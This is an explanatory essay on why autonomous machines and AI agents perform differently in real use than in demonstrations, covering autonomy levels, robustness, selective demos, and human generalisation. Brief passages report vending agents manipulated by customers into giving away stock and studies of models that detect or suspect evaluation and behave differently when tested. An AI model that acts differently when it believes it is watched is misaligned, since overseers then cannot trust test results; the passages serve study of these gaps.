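# Gaps between demonstrated and anticipated autonomous decision-making capability

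## What it means for a machine to decide on its own

An autonomous machine acts and decides without a person directing each step. Thermostats, planetary rovers and software that runs a shop can all count as autonomous, each within its own task and setting. Such machines have often done less in ordinary use than demonstrations led people to expect, and sometimes more than experts predicted. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs put an AI system called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas and took in more than $4,000 in fourteen days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). By November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

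Mona is an agent, the current term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It ordered stock and messaged instructions to the baristas, who made and served the coffee. Developers often compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, gives an AI model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by e-mail, keep the machine stocked and pay $2 a day for the site. Its score is the bank balance at the end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the ranking with an average of about $15,515 over five runs.

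### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Everyday speech uses "autonomy" in two senses, self-sufficiency and self-directedness, and *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argues that the difference affects what people claim about machines. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in "autonomous region". For a machine, self-sufficiency is how well it can do a task without help, and self-directedness is how far people allow it to act without outside control. Neither guarantees the other, since an owner can stop supervising a machine that cannot do its task alone, or closely supervise one that can.

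Bradshaw and colleagues drew the two as the axes of a diagram and named the trouble that lies in each corner.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

A machine in the "burden" corner has little capability and little freedom to act, so the work falls to its operators. Giving it more freedom without improving it leads to over-trust, where the machine acts in situations it isn't competent to handle. If designers improve it but still restrict its freedom, the result is under-reliance, where practice or policy stops a competent machine from doing what it could. On this view, designers should increase capability and freedom together. But a machine in the top right corner, with a lot of both, can leave the people around it unable to tell what it is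 doing, why, or when it will finish. David Woods, one of the four authors, calls this "strong silent automation".

The OECD's register of AI incidents includes a small case of over-trust, *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). The AI company Anthropic let agents manage vending machines in offices and newsrooms. Customers talked the agents into giving away stock, and losses exceeded $1,000.

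Bradshaw and colleagues give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, but because a failure would have been so expensive, a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. Whether this was a mistake is harder to judge than the diagram suggests, because the diagram has no axis for how serious an error would be. An agency that cannot send out a repair crew has reason to demand more proof of competence than a shopkeeper does. NASA under-relied on the rovers only if they were competent in the situations they would have met, and by restricting them it gave up a good way of finding out.

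A machine can be placed on the diagram only for a given task and setting. A home thermostat sits high on both axes because it controls the heating unsupervised, at least until it loses its calibration, but it was not designed to work outdoors in Antarctica. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which it performs adequately, and engineers call a system brittle if it fails suddenly outside that range. Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, because no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation.

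The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, had taken the same view a year earlier in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. It told commanders that no machine is completely autonomous, any more than a soldier is. Because people set the limits of every autonomous system and supervise it to some degree, the Board treated autonomy as something that people and machines achieve together rather than a property of the vehicle alone.

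Philosophers sometimes mean something more demanding by autonomy. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, distinguishes a machine that forms and revises its own goals from a machine, such as a self-driving car, to which people merely cede control within some domain. Wheeler builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden, who holds that autonomy varies by degree along three dimensions: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from a designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. A machine could score well on all three and still be bad at its job. Whether a café agent should place its own orders depends on whether it can manage stock, and hardly at all on whether it forms its own goals.

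### The dispute over levels of autonomy

Engineers have long wanted a single scale running from full human control to full autonomy. One influential version comes from Thomas Sheridan, whose early work for NASA sorted the ways people and machines collaborate into levels. The US military services later turned such levels into development roadmaps, with each level as a milestone for the next vehicle.

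The Defense Science Board reviewed many of the studies behind these roadmaps and called them counter-productive. Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer interact at a given moment in a mission, but the roadmaps wrongly used it to rank machines by difficulty. A mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at once, each with its own division of labour. A drone might hold its course unaided while one person interprets its camera images and another decides where it goes next, so no single level describes the drone. The Board also blamed the roadmaps for poor designs. Developers who aimed at the next level concentrated on the machine and neglected the displays and tools that operators use to work with it, and the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff. The Board wanted designers to state openly which functions go to the computer and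 which to a person, for each phase of a mission and each rank of user.

Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in response to the Board's report, which cites earlier work by Woods, so the two critiques are not independent. They list seven objections. The most damaging, which follows from their diagram, is that a scale needs an order, and it is unclear whether an incompetent machine allowed to act freely is more or less autonomous than a competent one under close supervision. Several others concern how people use levels. They say that a scale leads people to treat simultaneous activities as a sequence, neglects teamwork, and gives designers little guidance. These objections would matter more to someone building a drone than to someone who only needs a rough description of one.

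Many people now need rough descriptions of autonomy, and levels have come back into use with AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that levels help to settle where and when an agent needs oversight, since one that executes a predefined workflow may need little and one that acts independently may need much more. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send e-mail, run commands and manage files, places its agents at L2 on a six-level scale, L0 to L5, from Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). An L3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person, which the agents in the study could not reliably do. A reader who knows the scale can therefore tell from the label "L2" not to count on these agents to ask for help.

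Some newer scales also avoid the old fault of mixing competence with self-directedness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper illustrates the levels with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and receives the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI. A user acting as operator plans the work while the agent suggests search queries, whereas a user acting as consultant comments on research that the agent plans and carries out. Because the agent's competence never changes, the scale measures only self-directedness, and the objection about ordering is much weaker.

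*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that grades an agent's capability and permission separately, in five levels each. The agent's capability sets the maximum the company may allow it to do. The company then decides how far below that maximum to stay based on the risk, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who will answer for them. The paper compares this to an employee who is able to do a task but must still ask for approval. The scheme has few levels because lawyers and risk managers have to apply it alongside engineers, and the permission levels have plain descriptions that run from "hands on" to "mind off".

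Used this way, levels are a reasonable shorthand for what a machine is permitted to do, but they remain a poor measure of the machine itself. The Board's point about simultaneous functions also still applies. An agent that drafts letters, orders stock and pays invoices may warrant a different level for each task, and a single grade would hide those differences.

### Four gaps that people confuse

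Complaints that a machine "does not live up to expectations" can refer to any of four gaps, which have different causes and can each run in either direction.

Success in a demonstration may not carry over to actual use. A demonstration here means any success observed under particular conditions, stated or not, such as a benchmark score. In Andon Labs' first vending simulation, other AI programs played the customers. When Anthropic gave an agent a real shop in its office, people behaved less predictably, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

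The contrast persists with much stronger models. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real online businesses, and all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Seventy-seven hours is too short to judge the models' business ability, and they had to invent a product and find buyers, whereas the vending simulation supplies a machine, a site and a stream of customers. The Stockholm café's first weeks were also a poor sample of ordinary trade, because two one-off deals, for prepaid coffees and for the right to name a pastry, brought in $1,269.

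People can also use systems in ways that developers had not demonstrated or planned. The Defense Science Board admired how troops in combat adapted unmanned systems to purposes the engineers had not anticipated, but added that the services needed extra staff to work around the systems' limitations.

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, whereas reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does it. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that the café agent secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. An Andon Labs staff member suspected that the cause was the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once),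 because the agent had no record of earlier orders once they dropped out of the window. A thermostat, by contrast, can do very little but does it nearly every time. To be self-sufficient, a machine needs enough capability to do the task and enough reliability to be left alone with it.

Another gap is between when people expect a capability and when it arrives, which can be later or earlier than forecast. The earliest grand visions of AI promised agents that would learn their users' preferences and carry out tasks for them, but in 2025 Feng and colleagues were still describing those visions as newly within reach. In the other direction, Bradshaw and colleagues wrote in 2013 that even the most capable machine agents would remain limited in generality "for the foreseeable future". Thirteen years later, one agent could read a lease, turn down job applicants and negotiate with customers. That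 breadth is hard to reconcile with their forecast, even if the agent ordered bread poorly.

The diagram of over-trust and under-reliance describes the gap between a machine's capability and the authority people grant it. Vending machines that gave away their stock had too much authority. In 2012, the Defense Science Board found that much of the US military had the opposite problem, underusing proven functions such as automated take-off and landing, or automatic return to base when communications fail. The board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) was still urging the department to adopt autonomy faster. Tests of agents seldom help to detect either error. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks don't measure how much an agent's owners let it do. An observer who confused capability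 with authority would have underestimated the Mars rovers by counting only what they did unaided, or overestimated the café agent by treating its full control of its budget as a sign of competence.

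## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves out

Simulation and rapid prototyping let developers demonstrate nearly any ability under idealised conditions. Real conditions are seldom ideal, so a system also needs robustness, which means maintaining its performance when conditions differ from those of the test. The safety researcher David Woods named this difficulty "Doyle's Catch" in a 2016 essay, *The Risks of Autonomy*. People watching a demonstration usually have no way of telling how robust the system is.

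Woods took the idea, and most of the wording, from the control engineer John Doyle. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, wrote that it had become "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". They were writing about large engineered networks such as the internet. They thought engineers had become much better at designing and mass-producing networked devices than at predicting how the devices would behave together in use, so failures tended to be cryptic and catastrophic. They gave no figures for this and argued instead from their theory of why robustness is hard to build.

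### Robust yet fragile

Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances. To call something robust, an engineer therefore has to name the system, the property and the disturbances, and choose a measure of how much change is acceptable. A drone's ability to hold its course, for example, may be robust against a steady wind but not against gusts. In these terms, a system's operating envelope is the set of disturbances against which it is robust.

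Alderson and Doyle conclude that working under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity that robustness requires. In a virtual world such as the computer game *Second Life*, a designer can use one simple imaginary material to make a building that organises space and looks good. A real building needs a frame to bear loads, a roof to keep out water and insulation to hold heat, and most of these parts do the others' jobs badly. Similarly, a wind tunnel or a computer model captures lift, drag and propulsion well enough to show how an aeroplane flies in ideal conditions, but most of the complexity of a Boeing 777 lies in the control systems that keep it flying in other conditions. A successful demonstration may therefore come early in a project, even when the machine looks nearly finished.

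Engineers can make a system more robust by buying better components or installing backups, but neither helps much when the environment changes. According to Alderson and Doyle, such changes account for most of the complexity in engineered systems. Engineers handle them with feedback, in which sensors measure what the machine is doing and a controller corrects it. With feedback, a powerful but imprecise motor and a cheap, precise sensor can form a machine with much of the motor's power and the sensor's precision.

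Each of these additions can fail in new ways. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup flight computer to protect against a hardware fault in the main one. On the first flight, a software error crashed the main computer, and the rocket switched to the backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4 and had no purpose in that phase of the flight. Alderson and Doyle describe a spiral that makes systems "robust yet fragile". Engineers add complexity to fix a weakness, the stronger system takes on new uses, and the new uses and parts expose further weaknesses.

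For feedback control, part of this trade-off is a theorem. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that the loop damps the disturbance if the factor is below 1 and amplifies it if the factor is above 1. If the machine is stable without feedback and the loop responds weakly enough at high frequencies, Bode's integral formula states that

∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0.

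A feedback loop that damps disturbances at some frequencies has to amplify them at others. A controller that steadies a drone against slow gusts of wind will therefore make it less steady in some faster ones. The designer can choose which frequencies are amplified, ideally ones the drone will rarely meet, but cannot eliminate the amplification.

Bode's formula covers feedback loops that engineers can describe with linear equations. No comparable theorem covers a software agent that runs a shop, and Alderson and Doyle admit that the existing theories, each successful in its own field, do not yet form a general theory. Outside control theory, "robust yet fragile" is a generalisation from examples, many of them famous failures. Doyle's Catch is a warning about how much work remains after a demonstration, but some projects finish that work. Alderson and Doyle report that the 777 had flown for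 more than a decade without a fatality, and that its control systems make it far more robust than its components.

Woods had been describing a related weakness for years. In the slides of *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015), he calls machines "literal minded" because they cannot tell whether their model of the world fits the world they are in. When it doesn't, a machine can do the right thing for a situation that does not exist, and people have to notice and repair the mismatch. Developers usually make sure the model fits before a demonstration. They may not think of this as help, since they do it before the machine starts.

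### The case of brittle perception

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) traces the well-documented brittleness of computer vision to the way algorithms learn to recognise objects. On Cummings's account, a vision algorithm breaks an image into edges, where light areas meet dark ones, and learns from tens of thousands of examples which groups of edges go with which label. When snow hides part of a lane marking, the remaining edges no longer match what the algorithm has learned. A branch across a traffic sign causes the same problem, even on a sunny day. A human driver can infer where a partly hidden lane marking runs from the part that is visible.

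The account is somewhat simplified, because engineers do not program a deep neural network to look for edges. The network learns its own features from examples, and edges are often among the simplest. But the failures Cummings collects do not depend on that detail. In one experiment, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision algorithm classified it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. In another, changing a single pixel made an algorithm mislabel an object. By Alderson and Doyle's definition, such an algorithm can be robust to changes in distance and angle, which are common in its training images, but fragile to a few stickers, which are not. A test drive past ordinary signs would show the robustness but not the fragility.

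Engineers commonly respond by collecting more examples of whatever went wrong. Cummings doubts that this can go on forever, and compares it to plugging a dyke with a finger. Adding sensors can also create problems. A car with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, no longer depends on cameras alone, but whenever engineers install a new kind of lidar, they have to recalibrate and retrain the software that combines the sensors' readings. This is a small example of the spiral Alderson and Doyle describe, because the part that covers the camera's weakness also introduces untested conditions.

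Cummings also explains how organisations mistake a demonstration for a finished product. NASA grades new technology on a nine-level scale of readiness. A technology reaches level 6 when a prototype works in a "relevant" environment and, according to the US government auditors Cummings cites, level 7 when its final form works in a "realistic" one. She placed the driverless cars of the time at level 6, because companies had shown them mainly in places like Arizona and California and they were still unreliable in rain, snow and low sun. The words "relevant" and "realistic" are easy to confuse, and doing so can be expensive. The auditors found that for military technologies that programmes had rated at level 7 but that belonged at level 6, 60% of the cost growth came after production had begun.

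A long record of success can hide the same mistake. Versions of the Boeing 737 had flown for over fifty years, so people treated the 737 MAX as mature. But its control software was unlike that of the older aircraft, and Cummings puts it at level 5 or 6. Boeing had put new software into a proven airframe and relied on a record earned without that software. The engineers of Ariane 5 had similarly relied on their software's record in a different rocket.

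Parts of Cummings's article are now dated. She argued that machine learning lacks "top-down" reasoning, the use of expectations to fill in what cannot be seen, and that it would be unable to handle even simple negotiation under uncertainty for some time. Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service, and the agent in the Stockholm café bargained with customers, though not always well. Her advice on testing is less dated, because a relevant environment differs from a realistic one regardless of how the software reasons.

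### Conditions, runs, attempts and helpers

Developers can narrow the conditions of a demonstration without hiding anything. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that most deployed autonomous systems still operate under significant constraints on their surroundings, the people they deal with, or both, even when their developers call the setting "real-world". One example is DAISY, a medical system that takes input from real clinicians and sensors. Its developers have not yet evaluated it with real patients, and they have left patients, technicians and other clinicians out of its design.

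Simulations narrow the conditions further. *From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), which describes the programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, traces the difference between simulation and field use to perception, planning and control. Simulated sensors may miss the effects of weather and light. Simulated events tend to be more predictable than real ones, which makes a planner look better than it is. Simulated physics can leave out details of tyre friction or turbulence, so a drone that flies smoothly in simulation may drift off its path outdoors.

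A demonstration can legitimately use narrow conditions. A slow shuttle on a closed site needs to work only on that site, so a demonstration there is close to a full test. Problems arise when viewers assume that the result applies more widely, or when the shuttle's owner moves it to a public road.

A developer can also choose which run to show. Suppose a robot completes a task one time in ten, and the developer films twenty independent attempts. The chance of recording at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The video would be genuine and unedited, but viewers couldn't tell from it that the robot usually fails. Andon Labs avoids this problem in its vending simulation by reporting the average of five runs. A company that publishes one video should state how many attempts it made.

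Repeated attempts raise a different problem when they are part of how the system works. An agent may try a programming task twenty times and submit the version that passes the tests. The demonstration is fair if users can run the same tests, because they get the same benefit. The method fails where nobody can identify the good attempt in time, or where every attempt has consequences. For example, an agent ordering bread for a café cannot place twenty orders and keep only the best one.

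In other cases people secretly do some of the machine's work. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against the founder and former chief executive of the shopping company Nate, in a press release titled *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Nate promised that its app would let people buy from any online shop with a single tap, while AI chose the size, entered the billing and delivery details and confirmed the order. According to the indictment, the founder told investors that the app worked without human intervention except in certain "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million partly on such claims. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. They also allege that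 the founder restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. These are allegations, and the defendant is presumed innocent.

Most of the checks based on Doyle's Catch would not have exposed the alleged deception at Nate. The shops and customers were real, and a sceptical investor who bought a pair of trainers through the app could well have received them. More varied tests would not have helped, because the contractors could have handled those purchases too. To find out whether software or people were making the purchases, an investor would have needed the company's internal records or a test that human workers could not pass, such as thousands of purchases within a minute.

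Open human help is less of a problem because an observer can allow for it. Readers of reports about the Stockholm café, for example, knew that people were steaming the milk. But even open help is easy to undercount. A person may have written the instructions, cleaned up the data, restarted the program after a crash or stood by to stop it, and the user has to take over these tasks when the developers leave.

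### When the output is the product

For some outputs, a single success is enough. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture states that a wave may focus into a high peak for an instant, but extreme focusing cannot last. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the models produced the final proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean followed the next day.

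Lean is a programming language for writing out theorems and proofs in complete detail. A checking program rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from what came before. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the movement of fluids, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

Doyle's Catch does not apply to such a proof, because a theorem holds wherever its assumptions hold and does not have to be deployed in a rougher environment. The proof is just as strong if the models failed a thousand times before they succeeded. Even secret help from a mathematician would leave the theorem true, though it would change what people should conclude about the models. The exception covers only the output, so anyone who wants to know how often the same models could solve the next problem still has to ask about runs, attempts and helpers.

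The check also covers only the exact statement given to the checker. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere, a space with the same topology as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean verified the central theorem, that one such sphere exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the six papers released with it make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spheres. Those claims need separate checks.

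Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to verify quickly. When an internal model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Mathematicians may also want understanding as well as a correct proof, in which case work remains after the proof has been checked. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the announcement of the local smoothing proof, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

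Few of the tasks people give autonomous machines can be checked as thoroughly as a proof. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, explains that research on code and proofs suits AI because computers can run, repeat and check the results. In chemistry, a plan for making a molecule may look sound on a computer but fail because the laboratory lacks the right instruments or conditions. Software falls between proofs and chemistry, since tests can show that a program handles certain inputs but not that it will handle the others its users supply.

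A proof about a physical system applies to a mathematical description of the system, which may differ from the system itself. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof correctly shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite at some points under the equations, which cannot happen in nature. Similarly, an engineer may prove that a drone's software meets its specification, but the drone can still crash in conditions that the specification left out.

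### Demonstrations that understate ability

Demonstrations can also make a system look less capable than it is. One genuine success establishes a capability, but a failure shows only that the system did not succeed with those instructions and tools. The café agent's trouble with bread may be an example. If the limited context window was the cause, the same model might have ordered competently with a simple ledger. The café's owner still needs to judge the system as installed, since sandwiches are missing from the menu whatever the cause. A forecaster should give the failure less weight, because a ledger is easy to add.

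Tests that don't run the full system in its real operating conditions can miss strengths as well as faults. Alderson and Doyle note that engineers could test the components of Mars missions but not the full system in the conditions of space. Some missions failed because of trivial software errors, while the rovers "worked beyond all expectations".

An agent may also do badly because it misunderstands the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.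 Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

The experiment is evidence that an agent's idea of the objective affects its score. It does not show that tests understate ability in general, because Hsu and Arnesen measured whether agents responded properly to safety-related events, not how difficult a task they could complete. Tests could also overstate ability, since a system that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in use. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one new model nearly always considered the possibility that it was being tested. Testers cannot solve the problem simply by stating the objective, because an agent that knows a test is about warnings will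 look for them, while in ordinary use it has to notice them unprompted.

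## From one success to general ability

A fair demonstration shows that a machine did a task at least once. People who watch it often conclude that the machine, or its next version, will soon do every task of that kind. This conclusion depends on assumptions that people seldom state. An early and influential criticism of this reasoning concerned machine translation, where the assumptions are as follows.

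1. The machine translated some sentences well.
2. A person who translated them that well would understand both languages, so the machine must understand them too.
3. Anything that understands both languages can translate other texts as well.
4. The remaining mistakes are like the ones engineers have already fixed, so more work of the same kind will remove them.
5. That work will continue at its present pace.

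Therefore the machine will soon translate anything.

The assumptions about understanding concern the machine as it is now, while those about remaining mistakes and the pace of improvement concern its future. Either set can be wrong even if the other is right. A program might improve quickly without any real understanding. It might also understand both languages well and still make the same mistakes in legal contracts for decades.

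### The box in the pen

In June 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time staff and spent three million dollars a year. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reviewed the results. Programs could turn Russian, German or French texts into rough English that an expert reader could often use, and many researchers felt that a working system was very close. Bar-Hillel thought researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones.

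*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the review, contains Bar-Hillel's famous example. A boy called John has just found the toy box he was looking for, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" can mean either a writing tool or a playpen. Any reader who knows enough English chooses the playpen at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

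Grammar does not help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the research, expected that a program could determine a word's meaning by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. The story doesn't mention these sizes because its author can assume that readers know them.

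Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine this knowledge. He called the idea "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia. Even that might not be enough, because people work out many facts only when they need them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on without end, and nobody memorises such a list. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw these inferences when a person would.

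A program might pick the right meaning of "pen" by noticing the word "toy" nearby. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language* (1998), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a harder story. John plays beside his pen, draws a picture with a red pen, and then finds his toy box inside the pen. Clues to both meanings appear close together, so a program that only looks for related words nearby cannot choose between them.

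Bar-Hillel also explained why the remaining work can look small. If many words in a twenty-word Russian sentence have more than one English equivalent, the options multiply to a few tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four reduces these to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Its developers may feel that they have nearly finished because the program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but the four remaining words are the ones their methods could not settle. Bar-Hillel considered this a case of the "80% fallacy". The last 20% of the work takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and he expected a few per cent to stay permanently out of reach.

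Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like "The box was in the pen" occur, and admitted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, someone has to check a machine's translation before anyone can rely on it as they would on a qualified translator's. He thought that researchers who denied this had done practical harm, because their sponsors were waiting for full automation when they could have set up centres that combined machine translation with human editing.

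Dreyfus later popularized Bar-Hillel's general point as the "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his description of it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

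### Performance, competence and names

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to inferring what a machine understands from what it has done. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) separates performance, which is success at a particular task, from competence, which is the wider ability a person would need to succeed at it. The chess programs he describes play better than any human by searching through possible moves, but they cannot explain why a type of move is good or teach it to a beginner. Another program could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, as a person would, but could not tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. Brooks thought that a grotesque collage of body parts might fool it.

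How much the distinction matters depends on what someone wants from the machine. A person who only wants to win at chess needs performance, which the program supplies. The same person would be disappointed if they bought the program to teach them chess.

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) includes the same error in a longer list. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's explanation that people use someone's performance on one task as a cue to how well that person would do at others. Fluent language is an especially persuasive cue. In *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, Brooks suggests that people who see a language model write well assume it can also reason and do any white-collar job, because such jobs require people who are good with language.

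In 1960, some machine translation groups were prepared to accept errors in, say, 5% of sentences as long as the English read smoothly. Bar-Hillel preferred a clumsy translation that listed several options wherever the program was unsure. He worried that readers of a smooth translation would have few clues to which sentences were wrong and might act on a serious mistake.

Programmers can also mislead themselves through the names they choose. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for giving the main loop of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND", which he called a "wishful mnemonic". As Mitchell recounts, he advised them to call the loop "G0034" instead and then try to convince someone that G0034 does any understanding.

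STUDENT, a program Daniel Bobrow wrote in the 1960s to solve algebra problems stated in English, would have had trouble passing this test. It always treated "times" as multiplication, so it would have read "the number of times I went to the movies" as the product of two quantities. Bobrow described this limit and put "understanding" in quotation marks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, dropped the quotation marks and wrote that STUDENT "understands English".

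Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks. Researchers gave tests names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and when machines outscored people, news outlets reported that computers had become better than people at reading. But the tests covered only limited versions of the skills in their names. On many of them, machines could also use statistical patterns as shortcuts to the right answer without having the skill.

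Wishful naming is one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for AI's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment. Another is the first-step fallacy, the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. The third is the assumption that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. The fourth is the assumption that intelligence happens only in the brain, so that a computer with enough power and the right software could match it without a body. Against this last assumption, she cites evidence that human abstract thought draws on the brain's systems for sensing and movement, and that emotions help make intelligence possible.

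The argument about bodies is the weakest of the four when applied to machines. Evidence about how people think does not rule out other ways of doing the same tasks, and the models that proved major theorems in 2026 had no bodies. The argument about names has held up better, because anyone can apply McDermott's test to a new system without first defining intelligence.

### How people generalise from a machine's answers

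Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They showed online participants a question and asked how likely an unnamed model was to answer it correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks, covering subjects from law and literature to logical puzzles, and collected 18,972 examples of people revising or keeping their estimates.

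Most randomly chosen pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used it to select most of the later examples. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT correctly identified the one that did about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways, which depend on what the questions are about.

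People also don't infer general ability from every success. By BERT's estimate, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably not change anyone's confidence in answers about difficult chemistry, though a wrong answer might.

Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary case to show how sensible generalisation can still go wrong. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. A stronger model also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After trying both, a user gives the weaker model only arithmetic, and it is always right. The user concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the stronger model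 equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable calculus questions, it gets only two-thirds right.

In general, let h(x | f) be the probability that people give question x to model f, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model's accuracy in use is

Σₓ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

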